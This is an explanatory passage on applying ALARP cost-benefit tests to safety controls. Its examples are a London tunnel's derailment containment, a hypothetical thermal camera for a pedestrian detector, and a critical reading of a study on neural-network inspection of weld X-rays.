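Burke describes a decision about the Connaught Tunnel in London. Two tracks share a single bore, so a derailed train could hit one coming the other way. The project team considered derailment containment, a structure that stops a derailed train from straying far from its track.

Analysts used fault trees and event trees to estimate the harm from derailments in fatalities and weighted injuries, a unit that counts each injury as a fraction of a death. They expected 0.0066 a year without containment and about 0.0008 with it. The difference is 0.00581 a year, equivalent to preventing one death every 172 years.

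The project assessed the benefit over 50 years and used a factor of 3. Burke doesn't give the total in pounds, but he quotes a rail industry value of £1,826,000 per fatality, which gives

$$0.00581 \times 50 \times £1{,}826{,}000 \approx £530{,}000$$

Multiplying by 3 gives a spending limit of about £1.59 million. If containment cost no more than that over 50 years, the project had to install it.

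This sum gives a death prevented in 50 years the same value as one prevented tomorrow. Analysts usually discount future amounts, giving them less weight the later they fall. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 3.5 per cent a year for short-term proposals. HSE applies an effective rate of 1.5 per cent to safety benefits, reasoning that people value safety about 2 per cent more each year as they become richer. Burke uses the same two rates and lowers each by half a percentage point after 30 years. Discounting this way reduces the benefit to about £377,000 and the spending limit to £1.13 million.

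Burke doesn't report what containment cost. Suppose it cost £1 million to install and £10,000 a year to maintain. Without discounting, the total is £1.5 million, within the limit of £1.59 million. With discounting, the cost falls to £1.24 million, but the limit falls further, to £1.13 million, so the project could argue for leaving containment out. Discounting weakens the case for a control when most of the cost comes at the start and the benefit is spread over decades.

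Neither calculation would have settled the question alone. A railway standard already called for adequate containment where a derailment would have severe effects. Relevant good practice is the usual starting point for these decisions, and HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against it.

Analysts studied the tunnel six times between November 2012 and May 2016. A control usually becomes more expensive as a project advances. Burke quotes rail guidance that a company can't plead excessive cost for a measure it could and should have identified earlier. For example, the makers on the base can't use the extra cost of refitting finished vehicles to justify leaving out a second camera if they should have identified the idea before building them.

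### A thermal camera with an uncertain gain

The tunnel analysts could draw on long experience of trains and track, but the gain from a machine-learning control is often much less certain. One example is the thermal camera that the makers on the base are considering for use at dusk. All figures in this example are invented.

Fitting the camera to the vehicles, training a second network on its images and testing the result would cost £400,000 over ten years. At present the detector's misses at dusk cause 0.20 injuries a year. One in ten of these injuries would be fatal, and each of the others would keep someone off work for at least a week. At HSE's current values, the average injury therefore counts as a loss of about £267,000. The makers' best estimate is that the camera would prevent half the injuries. However, few people have tested such a camera in similar conditions, and it could prevent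 anywhere from 0.02 to 0.20 injuries a year.

| Injuries prevented a year | Benefit over ten years | Cost divided by benefit | Verdict with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | £53,000 | 7.5 | May leave it out |
| 0.10 | £267,000 | 1.5 | Must fit it |
| 0.20 | £535,000 | 0.75 | Must fit it |

The verdict changes at 0.05 injuries prevented a year, which is a quarter of the injuries at dusk. The makers therefore only need to know whether the gain is above or below this figure. A test like the earlier one for the lamp might not settle this. That test put the lamp's gain at between 3 and 17 fewer misses per 1,000, a range that includes the 5 per 1,000 that make up a quarter of the misses.

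HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the analyst has used the extreme value, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this uncertainty is not a compelling reason to leave a control out. A team that used only the lowest estimate of the gain would get a ratio of 7.5, which is 2.5 times the disproportion factor. An inspector should reject that argument, because the gain could be ten times larger. While the range remains this wide, the makers could justify leaving the camera out only by showing that it would cost more than £1.6 million, which is grossly disproportionate even to a gain of 0.20. If they could show that the gain was only 0.02, any cost above £160,000 would be enough.

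Uncertainty therefore counts against the party that wants to leave the control out, which gives the makers a reason to pay for better tests. However, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013) note in *Interpreting ALARP* that there is no consensus on whether to use the worst case or the expected value in these decisions. A test also removes no risk by itself, so if a larger test would cost nearly as much as the camera, the makers would do better to fit the camera.

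### Two claims and a rule for stopping

Besides deciding which separate pieces of equipment are worth their cost, the makers of a trained model need some basis for deciding when to stop spending on the model itself, since they can always collect more images or train another version.

The AMLAS method asks them to show that each stage of development was sufficient. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, describe a difficulty with this. A claim of sufficient safety eventually splits into claims that the training data are good enough and that the model is correct enough, but how good one must be depends on the other. In 2021, German researchers proposed a different structure that splits the argument near the top into two claims, each with its own test of acceptable risk:

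- The component meets a fixed numerical target, with a stated level of statistical confidence.
- The remaining risk from the component's errors is ALARP.

Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that must recognise when a person signals it to go first. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave. The target might be no more than one such error in a set number of cases, perhaps based on how safely a human operator drives. They suggest allowing only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the test wrongly confirms that the target is met. For a test with no failures, this requires about three times as many trials as the usual 95 per cent confidence.

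They then match each phase of the work to the claim or claims it supports. Building and analysing the model supports only the ALARP claim, because the developers are still making improvements and have not yet tested the finished component on fresh data. The final test supports only the numerical target, because it is meant to measure the model, not improve it. The specification and the monitoring in service support both claims.

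The numerical target and the ALARP claim each rule out systems that the other would allow. The researchers mention a leading traffic-sign recogniser that might get one stop sign in 200 wrong. Its developers may have done everything practicable, but it would fail the numerical target because a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way. The ALARP claim rules out a detector that meets its target when a week's work on the training images would halve the remaining misses.

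To support the ALARP claim, the researchers propose that developers track how much improvement each kind of quality work brings for its cost, and stop that work when the improvement levels off. For example, developers would keep searching for better training settings as long as the model kept improving by a reasonable amount.

A reviewer can check "reasonably" only against a figure, which the inequality can supply. On the base, removing 1 per cent of the misses at dusk would prevent 0.002 injuries a year, worth about £5,300 over ten years. Multiplying that by a factor of 3 gives about £16,000, so the makers should carry out any further round of work that achieves this reduction for less.

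The rule still has a weakness, because progress can level off in one kind of work while another kind would help. Developers who have tried hundreds of training settings may see no further improvement, even when 500 new pictures of people in dark clothing would cut the misses considerably. To support the ALARP claim, they need to apply the rule to the whole list of possible controls, not only to work already under way.

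### Why one hazard at a time can give the wrong answer

Menon and colleagues, then at Adelard, looked at real safety cases from several industries and found a common argument that the system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. The cases typically didn't justify this step, and either claim can be true without the other.

Makers can wrongly reject a control that reduces several risks if they compare its full cost with each benefit separately. Suppose a better camera costs £300,000 and reduces the risk at dusk, in glare and in rain, with a benefit of £40,000 in each case. An analyst who assesses each hazard separately gets a cost-to-benefit ratio of 7.5 each time and rejects the camera. The combined benefit is £120,000, which gives a ratio of 2.5, so the makers must fit the camera if the factor is 3. Menon and colleagues give the example of software-checking tools, which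 may be too expensive for one system but worth buying for several.

Conflicts between controls have the opposite effect. A measure against fire on a submarine may increase the risk of drowning. On the base, a lower detection threshold protects pedestrians but causes more sudden braking, which endangers drivers behind. An analysis that covered only the risk to pedestrians would overstate the net benefit of lowering the threshold.

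A shared resource can also run out. One remote supervisor might be an adequate control for a stuck vehicle, a blocked road or a failed camera when each is analysed separately, on the assumption that it gets the supervisor's full attention. If all three happen in the same minute, the supervisor may not deal properly with any of them.

Menon and colleagues therefore compare complete designs. Let $R$ be the risk of the whole system, $C$ its cost, $V$ the value of removing one unit of risk and $D$ the disproportion factor. In these terms, a design is not ALARP if some alternative has a lower risk $R'$ and a cost $C'$ such that

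$$C' - C \le D\,V\,(R - R')$$

An alternative that is both safer and cheaper always meets this condition.

Contracts can make this comparison difficult. Menon and colleagues describe a military system in which one group is responsible for training and another for operations. Training only in daylight makes training safer but leaves crews less prepared for night operations. If each group must show that its own part is ALARP and neither sees the other's figures, they may shift risk back and forth without anyone calculating the total. A base that buys its vehicle from one contractor and its road layout from another could have the same problem.

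Several designs may pass the test but distribute the risk differently. One might greatly reduce the danger to pedestrians, who face the most risk, which Menon and colleagues call "fairness in outcome". Another might slightly reduce the danger to both pedestrians and drivers, which they call "fairness in improvement". If the total risk and the cost are the same, the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

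HSE also wants companies to assess hazards and locations together, but if a control is too expensive to install everywhere, it recommends asking whether the control is practicable in the most dangerous places. For example, the makers might reject thermal cameras for the whole fleet but fit them to the two vehicles that run past the canteen at dusk.

### Where cost is no defence

Even in Britain, the makers can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, poor engineering or a breach of a specific legal duty. When several options pass the test, HSE expects the one that leaves the least risk, and it won't accept a less protective option on the grounds that it is much cheaper.

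Elsewhere in Europe, the wording of the test depends on the product:

| Product | Test | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace risks in Britain | As low as reasonably practicable | A reason to omit a control only if grossly disproportionate |
| Medical devices in the EU | Reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk | Not a reason to omit a control |
| Machinery in the EU | Eliminate risks or reduce them as far as possible, given the state of the art | The 2006 directive allows for economic requirements in its preamble |
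| Road vehicles, under ISO/PAS 8800 | Absence of unreasonable risk | No set ratio of cost to benefit |
| High-risk AI in the EU, under the 2024 AI Act | Reduce risks as far as technically feasible; the remaining risk must be acceptable | Not among the stated limits |

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation has the clearest rule. It defines "as far as possible" by the effect on benefit and risk, so a manufacturer may reject an alarm because it would distract surgeons at a critical moment, but not only because it is expensive. Under the AI Act, a developer could argue that a control doesn't work or isn't technically feasible. Price alone would be a weak argument, although the word "acceptable" leaves room for judgement.

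The test in ISO/PAS 8800 comes from ISO 26262, which defines unreasonable risk according to society's moral concepts. The definition includes no figure that a car maker could calculate, so two companies could decide differently about the same control.

A new EU machinery regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Wolny and colleagues use a system that detects people near a machine to show how the regulation interacts with the AI Act. The Act treats such a safety component as high-risk only if the machinery rules require an outside body to assess it. They always require this if the system continues to learn in use. If its training is fixed, the requirement may depend on whether an official European standard for the product exists, so the same detector could stop being high-risk once a standard is published.

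The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so the vehicle on the base would be exempt. If its makers later sold it to factories in the EU, they would need to review every control they had left out because of cost.

### Objections to the calculation

Critics object that the arithmetic is more precise than the knowledge behind it. The tunnel analysts gave the reduction in risk to three significant figures, for an event they expected to be extremely rare. For a new kind of detector, even the first digit may be wrong. HSE largely concedes this, since it never accepts a cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an ALARP argument. In practice, companies often do no cost-benefit analysis. Arup heard that people at Network Rail rarely use quantitative analysis to test whether a measure is reasonably practicable, except at level crossings.

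Burke recommends starting with a qualitative comparison. After a safety review identified the danger of road vehicles crashing onto the track at a new station near Leeds, engineers rated the possible barriers by benefit and effort. Retractable bollards scored high on both, so they remained an option. Large concrete planters offered a high benefit for little effort, and the engineers chose them without assigning a monetary value to a life. If this kind of comparison gives no clear answer, the break-even point, such as the camera's 0.05 injuries a year, is more informative than a single ratio.

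Others object to pricing lives at all. HSE's £2,264,000 is an average for comparing small reductions in risk spread over many people. It doesn't permit anyone to let a particular person die to save that sum. Makers who refuse to name a figure still have to decide whether each control is worth its cost. In the central estimate, the thermal camera would prevent a tenth of a death over ten years for £400,000. Makers who rejected it would have implicitly decided that preventing a death was not worth £4 million.

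The objection is stronger against the way some organisations set the values. Arup reports that Ireland's main-line railway triples its value for a death when it has the main duty of care, and halves it when the victim was acting illegally. A trespasser's death therefore counts one-sixth as much as the death of someone in the railway's care. People may reasonably reject that judgement, but they can challenge it only because the railway has stated it. British government departments also estimate the value of life in different ways, and *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework to make their decisions consistent.

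The most serious practical problem is that the company that would pay for a control usually also estimates its cost and benefit, and can have a strong incentive to decide against it. HSE puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, of which the employer bears only £111,200, or about 5 per cent. A company that counted only its own losses would reject most of the controls that the law requires.

The burden of proof and the disproportion factor both make it harder to leave a control out, and inspectors can challenge inflated costs. There is some evidence that companies don't always find in their own favour. In *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, a letter from Britain's rail regulator, Godfrey and Hines (2026) report three cases in which Network Rail used its own cost-benefit tool to respond to accident investigators' recommendations. The company rejected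 changes to existing train-protection equipment after a collision near Salisbury, but accepted improvements to the management of trackside vegetation after two other accidents.

Network Rail made all the estimates itself, and three cases are too few to show that they were sound. The problem is worse for a machine-learning component, because the developer often holds the only test data and an inspector has no industry figures to compare them with. The accountable person can rely less on the developer by having someone outside the project recalculate the ratio from the raw test results, using the highest plausible gain and the lowest plausible cost. If the control still fails the cost-benefit test on those figures, the developer's optimism or self-interest can't be the reason for leaving it out.

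## A worked case: a neural network that inspects welds

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps, from test scores to risk and from risk to cost, to the question of when a neural network should take over from the people who check X-ray images of welds. Three of the five authors list HSE among their affiliations.

Faulty welds can cause pipelines, pressure vessels and bridges to fail, so contractors X-ray a share of them. For steel storage tanks, the share ranges from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the type of weld and the thickness and strength of the steel. An inspector may need several minutes to study each image, whereas a trained model takes almost no time.

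### The test results

The model sorts each image into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (trapped gas bubbles) and lack of penetration, which means that the weld metal hasn't filled the full depth of the joint. Di Francesco and colleagues tested it on 246 images:

| True state | Model: no anomaly | Model: cracking | Model: porosity | Model: lack of penetration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
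| No anomaly | 72 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 77 |
| Cracking | 2 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Porosity | 7 | 0 | 37 | 1 | 45 |
| Lack of penetration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The model was right 94 per cent of the time. Its most dangerous errors were labelling nine defective welds "no anomaly", because nobody would repair them.

### Three ways to inspect

Di Francesco and colleagues compare three options:

- Manual inspection: an inspector reads every image and never makes a mistake.
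- Full automation: the contractor repairs whatever the model reports. If the repair crew finds a different defect from the one reported, the contractor pays for both repairs.
- Hybrid: the contractor sends an image to the same perfect inspector if the model reports cracking or lack of penetration, and otherwise acts on the model's output.

They use the following costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Inspector reads one image | £350 |
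| Repair of cracking | £1,000 |
| Repair of porosity | £500 |
| Repair of lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Failure from unrepaired lack of penetration | £97,500 on average |
| Failure from unrepaired cracking | Half of that |
| Failure from unrepaired porosity | A tenth of that |

The average failure cost covers two kinds of failure. About three-quarters are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average.

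### From counts to probabilities

The model made no errors on the 60 test images of lack of penetration, but it could still make errors on other images of that defect. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference to estimate a range of possible error rates from each row of test results.

For each true state, the model has four unknown probabilities, one for each output, which add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible each possible set of four probabilities is. The starting point, or prior, is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1), which treats every set as equally plausible. To update it, the analyst simply adds the test counts. If $n_1$ to $n_4$ are the counts in one row, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

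$$\text{Dirichlet}(1+n_1,\ 1+n_2,\ 1+n_3,\ 1+n_4)$$

and the average probability of output $j$ is

$$\frac{n_j+1}{N+4}$$

where $N$ is the number of images in the row. The prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary image for each output. For cracking, the average probability of "no anomaly" is 3 in 68, or 4.4 per cent, compared with 2 in 64 in the test. For lack of penetration it is 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent, although the test contained no such error.

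### From probabilities to expected cost

The expected cost of an option follows from the earlier risk formula, with money as the measure of harm. For a weld with lack of penetration under full automation, the calculation is:

| Model's output | Probability | What the contractor pays for | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 1/64 | Failure | £97,500 | £1,523 |
| Cracking | 1/64 | Both repairs | £4,000 | £63 |
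| Porosity | 1/64 | Both repairs | £3,500 | £55 |
| Lack of penetration | 61/64 | The right repair | £3,000 | £2,859 |

The total is £4,500. Di Francesco and colleagues report £4,501.77, and the small difference comes from their use of random samples.

Whether the model or the inspector is cheaper for this defect depends on the prior, which accounts for the entire £1,523 for failures. With the raw test rates, full automation would cost £3,000 per weld with this defect, £350 less than manual inspection. With the prior, it costs £1,150 more than manual inspection. A prior of half an imaginary image per output, also common in statistics, would give a total of about £3,770.

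That doesn't make the prior too cautious. By the earlier formula for tests without failures, 60 images without an error show with 95 per cent confidence only that the model misses at most 4.9 per cent of such welds. At that rate, failures would add about £4,750 per weld. More testing would reduce the prior's influence. After 271 images without an error, full automation would become cheaper than manual inspection for lack of penetration.

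These figures also treat the 60 images as independent. The images come from RIAWELC, a public collection of 24,407 images according to *Advancing Welding Defect Detection in Maritime Operations via Adapt-WeldNet* (2025). Porat, Eden and Cohen (2026) point out in *LIPS-PC* that the collection shows only about 29 physical welds. If the model always gave the same result for every image of a weld, the 60 images would count as at most 29 independent ones, and the expected cost of failures would rise from £1,523 to about £2,950. Porat and colleagues also warn that a random split can put nearly identical images in both the training and test sets, which would make any model look better than it is.

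### When the hybrid is cheaper

Di Francesco and colleagues report these expected costs per image:

| True state | Manual | Full automation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £92.55 | £43.82 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,155.79 | £3,440.96 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424.17 | £2,282.77 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,501.77 | £4,825.18 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect. The contractor has to choose before knowing which welds are defective, so the choice depends on how common defects are.

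For each sound weld, the hybrid saves £350 − £43.82 = £306.18 compared with manual inspection. For each defective weld it costs more: £2,090.96 for cracking, £1,432.77 for porosity and £1,475.18 for lack of penetration. If the three defects are equally common, the average is £1,666.30. With $q$ as the share of sound welds, the two options cost the same when

$$306.18\,q = 1{,}666.30\,(1-q)$$

which gives $q = 0.845$. The hybrid is therefore cheaper only if more than about 84.5 per cent of the welds are sound. For 1,000 welds of which 90 per cent are sound, manual inspection and repairs would cost £500,000 and the hybrid about £391,000. If only 80 per cent are sound, manual inspection would cost £650,000 and the hybrid about £738,000. Full automation is never the cheapest of the three with this mix of defects.

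The porosity costs in the table don't follow from the published test results, which give about £2,153 for full automation and £2,032 for the hybrid. The reported costs would fit a test in which the model recognised 30 images of porosity instead of 37. Correcting the costs lowers the threshold only slightly, from 84.5 to 83.8 per cent. The calculations below use the published test results and the same equal mix of defects.

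### What more testing is worth

A contractor who is unsure about the model's error rates could pay for more tests before choosing. Value of information analysis estimates how much those tests are worth by comparing the expected cost of the best choice now with the expected cost of choosing after the results arrive. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) traces the method to work by Raiffa and Howard in the 1960s. Information has value only if it could change the decision, as *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) notes of inspections in general.

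Perfect information is the easiest case to calculate, and it sets an upper limit on what any real test is worth. If $R_m(\theta)$ is the cost of option $m$ when the model's true error rates are $\theta$, the value is

$$\min_m \mathbb{E}\left[R_m(\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_m R_m(\theta)\right]$$

For the first term, the contractor averages over the uncertainty and then picks one option. For the second, the contractor learns the error rates first and picks the best option for each possibility.

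Manual inspection is currently the best choice for lack-of-penetration defects, at £3,350. Full automation would be cheaper if the model labelled fewer than about one in 290 welds with this defect as sound. The posterior probability of this is about 20 per cent, and the average saving in that case would be about £170 per weld. Perfect information is therefore worth about £33 per weld, or £3,300 per 100 welds.

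Di Francesco and colleagues report a higher limit of £5,107 per 100 radiographs with lack of penetration. Their calculation apparently assumes that the contractor also learns what each failure would cost, which no test of the model could reveal. Repeating the calculation on that assumption gives about £5,100.

For sound welds, they find that further verification is worth nothing, because the hybrid stays cheapest whatever the test results are. They conclude that testing should focus on cases where it could change a decision, even if the model's error rates are more uncertain elsewhere. They propose that the model's risk is ALARP once further verification would cost more than it is worth.

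That proposal is hard to accept, even in its own example. The contractor starts with a perfect inspector, so no test result could reduce the number of failures. The only possible change is to replace manual inspection with automation, which saves inspection fees but allows some failures. The £5,107 is therefore the value of a possible saving, and it does not show whether the contractor has reduced risk far enough.

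The limit also applies to welds already known to have lack of penetration. In a real project, the contractor has to choose one option for a mix of welds. If 99 per cent are sound, the hybrid would stay cheaper than manual inspection unless the model missed well over half of all defects. Given the existing tests, that is very unlikely, so more testing would have almost no value to this contractor.

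### Performance as risk and the trade-off result

The study supplies much of what Bloomfield and colleagues request under ER5, the evidence that the risk is tolerable. It includes performance measures, an explicit conversion from errors to consequences, and a treatment of uncertainty that a reviewer can check by hand. The conversion gives more weight to missing a crack than to reporting one in a sound weld.

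It is less detailed about the defects, giving each kind a single miss rate regardless of size. Inspection engineers usually judge a method by its probability of detection, a curve that shows how the chance of finding a flaw changes with its size. Tyystjärvi, Virkkunen and colleagues (2022) say in *Automated defect detection in digital radiography of aerospace welds using deep learning* that industry would need such standard measures before accepting a model. If the two missed cracks were the largest in the test set, half the average failure cost would probably be too low for them.

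The comparison of the three options is also the kind of trade-off result ER7 requires. But the study adds inspection fees, repairs and failures into one total, so a reader can't see how much of the hybrid's advantage comes from accepting more failures. In the project with 1,000 welds, 100 of them defective, the hybrid would leave unrepaired about seven defective welds that a perfect inspector would have caught.

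### The controls left out of the comparison

ER6, the evidence that the makers have identified the possible controls, is the weakest part. Di Francesco and colleagues compare three options but do not search systematically for others. They say a full review of the model's risk would include a failure modes and effects analysis, which studies how each part could fail and what would happen as a result.

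The paper uses two methods that can reveal how the model fails. In a counterfactual analysis, software gradually alters an image of a weld with lack of penetration until the model labels it "no anomaly". A saliency map shows which pixels most affected the output. Both methods pointed to the dark line where weld metal was missing, which is some evidence that the model uses the right feature. Neither method produces a list of controls, and the example covers only one image, which the model had classified correctly.

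A search would probably have exposed a problem with the hybrid, which misses exactly as many defects as full automation. A defect is missed when the model labels its image "no anomaly", or when the model gives it the wrong defect label and the repair crew fails to correct the label. The study assumes that crews always correct wrong labels, so only defects in images labeled "no anomaly" lead to failure. The hybrid sends none of those images to the inspector, so the inspector only prevents unnecessary repairs.

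Suppose the contractor did the opposite and sent every "no anomaly" image to the perfect inspector, while repairing whatever the model reported. Every defect would be repaired. The expected cost would be £408 for a sound weld and about £1,600 for a defective one, compared with £350 and £1,850 for manual inspection. This option would be as safe as manual inspection, and cheaper if fewer than about 81 per cent of the welds were sound. The contractor could also consider sending only the doubtful "no anomaly" images to an inspector, adding a second model, or checking some welds with ultrasound.

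### If the inspector makes mistakes

Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect inspector is unrealistic, but chose one as the hardest standard for the model to beat. *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (Larouzee, Martin and Calmon, 2023) describes a case of imperfect inspection at a French nuclear plant. Five qualified people made six readings of three sets of radiographs of the same weld, and none recorded a crack-like mark. In 2016, 13 months after the last inspection, the weld leaked steam. Specialists then re-examined the old radiographs and found a mark 70 millimetres long.

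Errors of this kind aren't entirely random. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, had five inspectors look twice at simulated X-ray images containing 105 cracks. Detection depended most on the crack, although the inspectors also differed appreciably. Turning a very tight crack by a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can make it disappear from the image, and then neither a person nor a model could find it.

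Larouzee and colleagues quote a standard figure of 0.02 for the probability of a faulty diagnosis, before adjusting for working conditions. Suppose the inspector overlooks 2 per cent of defects of every kind, including ones that the model has correctly reported, and the contractor then leaves those welds unrepaired. The cheapest of the three original options changes as follows:

| Share of welds that are sound | Perfect inspector | Inspector who overlooks 2% |
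|---|---|---|
| Below 61% | Manual | Manual |
| 61% to 84% | Manual | Full automation |
| 84% to 96% | Hybrid | Full automation |
| Above 96% | Hybrid | Hybrid |

Full automation was never the best choice before, but it is now the cheapest when between 61 and 96 per cent of the welds are sound. The hybrid does badly because the inspector can overrule the model when it is right, and one such mistake about lack of penetration costs far more than the unnecessary repairs the inspector prevents. The hybrid avoids this loss if the inspector overlooks only defects that the model has also missed. The contractor would need to test people and the model on the same welds to find out how far their errors overlap.

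Seeing the model's output first may also influence an inspector's judgement. Participants in the workshops that reviewed the Adelard templates raised this as a defeater for any requirement that a person review a machine's decision. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest responding with thorough training, further checks and clear displays.

### Gross disproportion

Di Francesco and colleagues choose the option with the lowest total cost, so they would drop a control as soon as it costs more than it saves. British law requires a control's cost to be grossly disproportionate to its benefit before it can be dropped. In this case, the contractor wants to drop manual inspection.

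If 90 per cent of the 1,000 welds are sound, manual inspection would cost about £293,000 more than the hybrid in fees and repairs, and would prevent failures costing about £176,000. The added cost is 1.7 times the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the contractor would have to keep manual inspection, even though the hybrid is cheaper overall. The share of sound welds needed to justify the hybrid rises from 84 per cent to about 94 per cent with a factor of 3, and to 98 per cent with a factor of 10.

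These figures treat the whole failure cost as harm to people. HSE would subtract the contractor's own savings, such as avoided damage to equipment, from the cost of inspection, but the study doesn't separate those savings from the harm to people. Good practice could also settle the matter before anyone calculates a ratio. If regulators already expect a qualified inspector to read these radiographs, the contractor would have to show that the hybrid controls the risk at least as well. The hybrid doesn't match a perfect inspector, because it leaves about 4 per cent of cracks unrepaired.

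### Harm counted only as money

The average major failure in the study costs £240,000, roughly a tenth of HSE's £2,264,000 value for a fatal injury. If one in ten major failures killed someone and the study's costs didn't already include this, the average failure cost would rise from £97,500 to about £154,000. The hybrid would then be cheaper only if more than 89 per cent of the welds were sound, even without a disproportion factor.

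Another assumption has the opposite effect. The study counts the full cost of a failure for every weld left with lack of penetration, as if each would fail. If only one in ten unrepaired defects of each kind led to a failure, the hybrid's cost would be within a few pounds of manual inspection's even if every weld were defective, and the hybrid would be cheaper for any project with a reasonable number of sound welds. The probability that a defective weld fails could therefore matter more than the results of any further test of the model.

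A total in pounds also can't show whether the risk is tolerable. Di Francesco and colleagues say the final record should include evidence that it is, but their example has no limit to compare the risk with. The contractor would need to estimate how many ruptures a year the missed defects would cause, how many people would be nearby, and how likely each of them would be to die.
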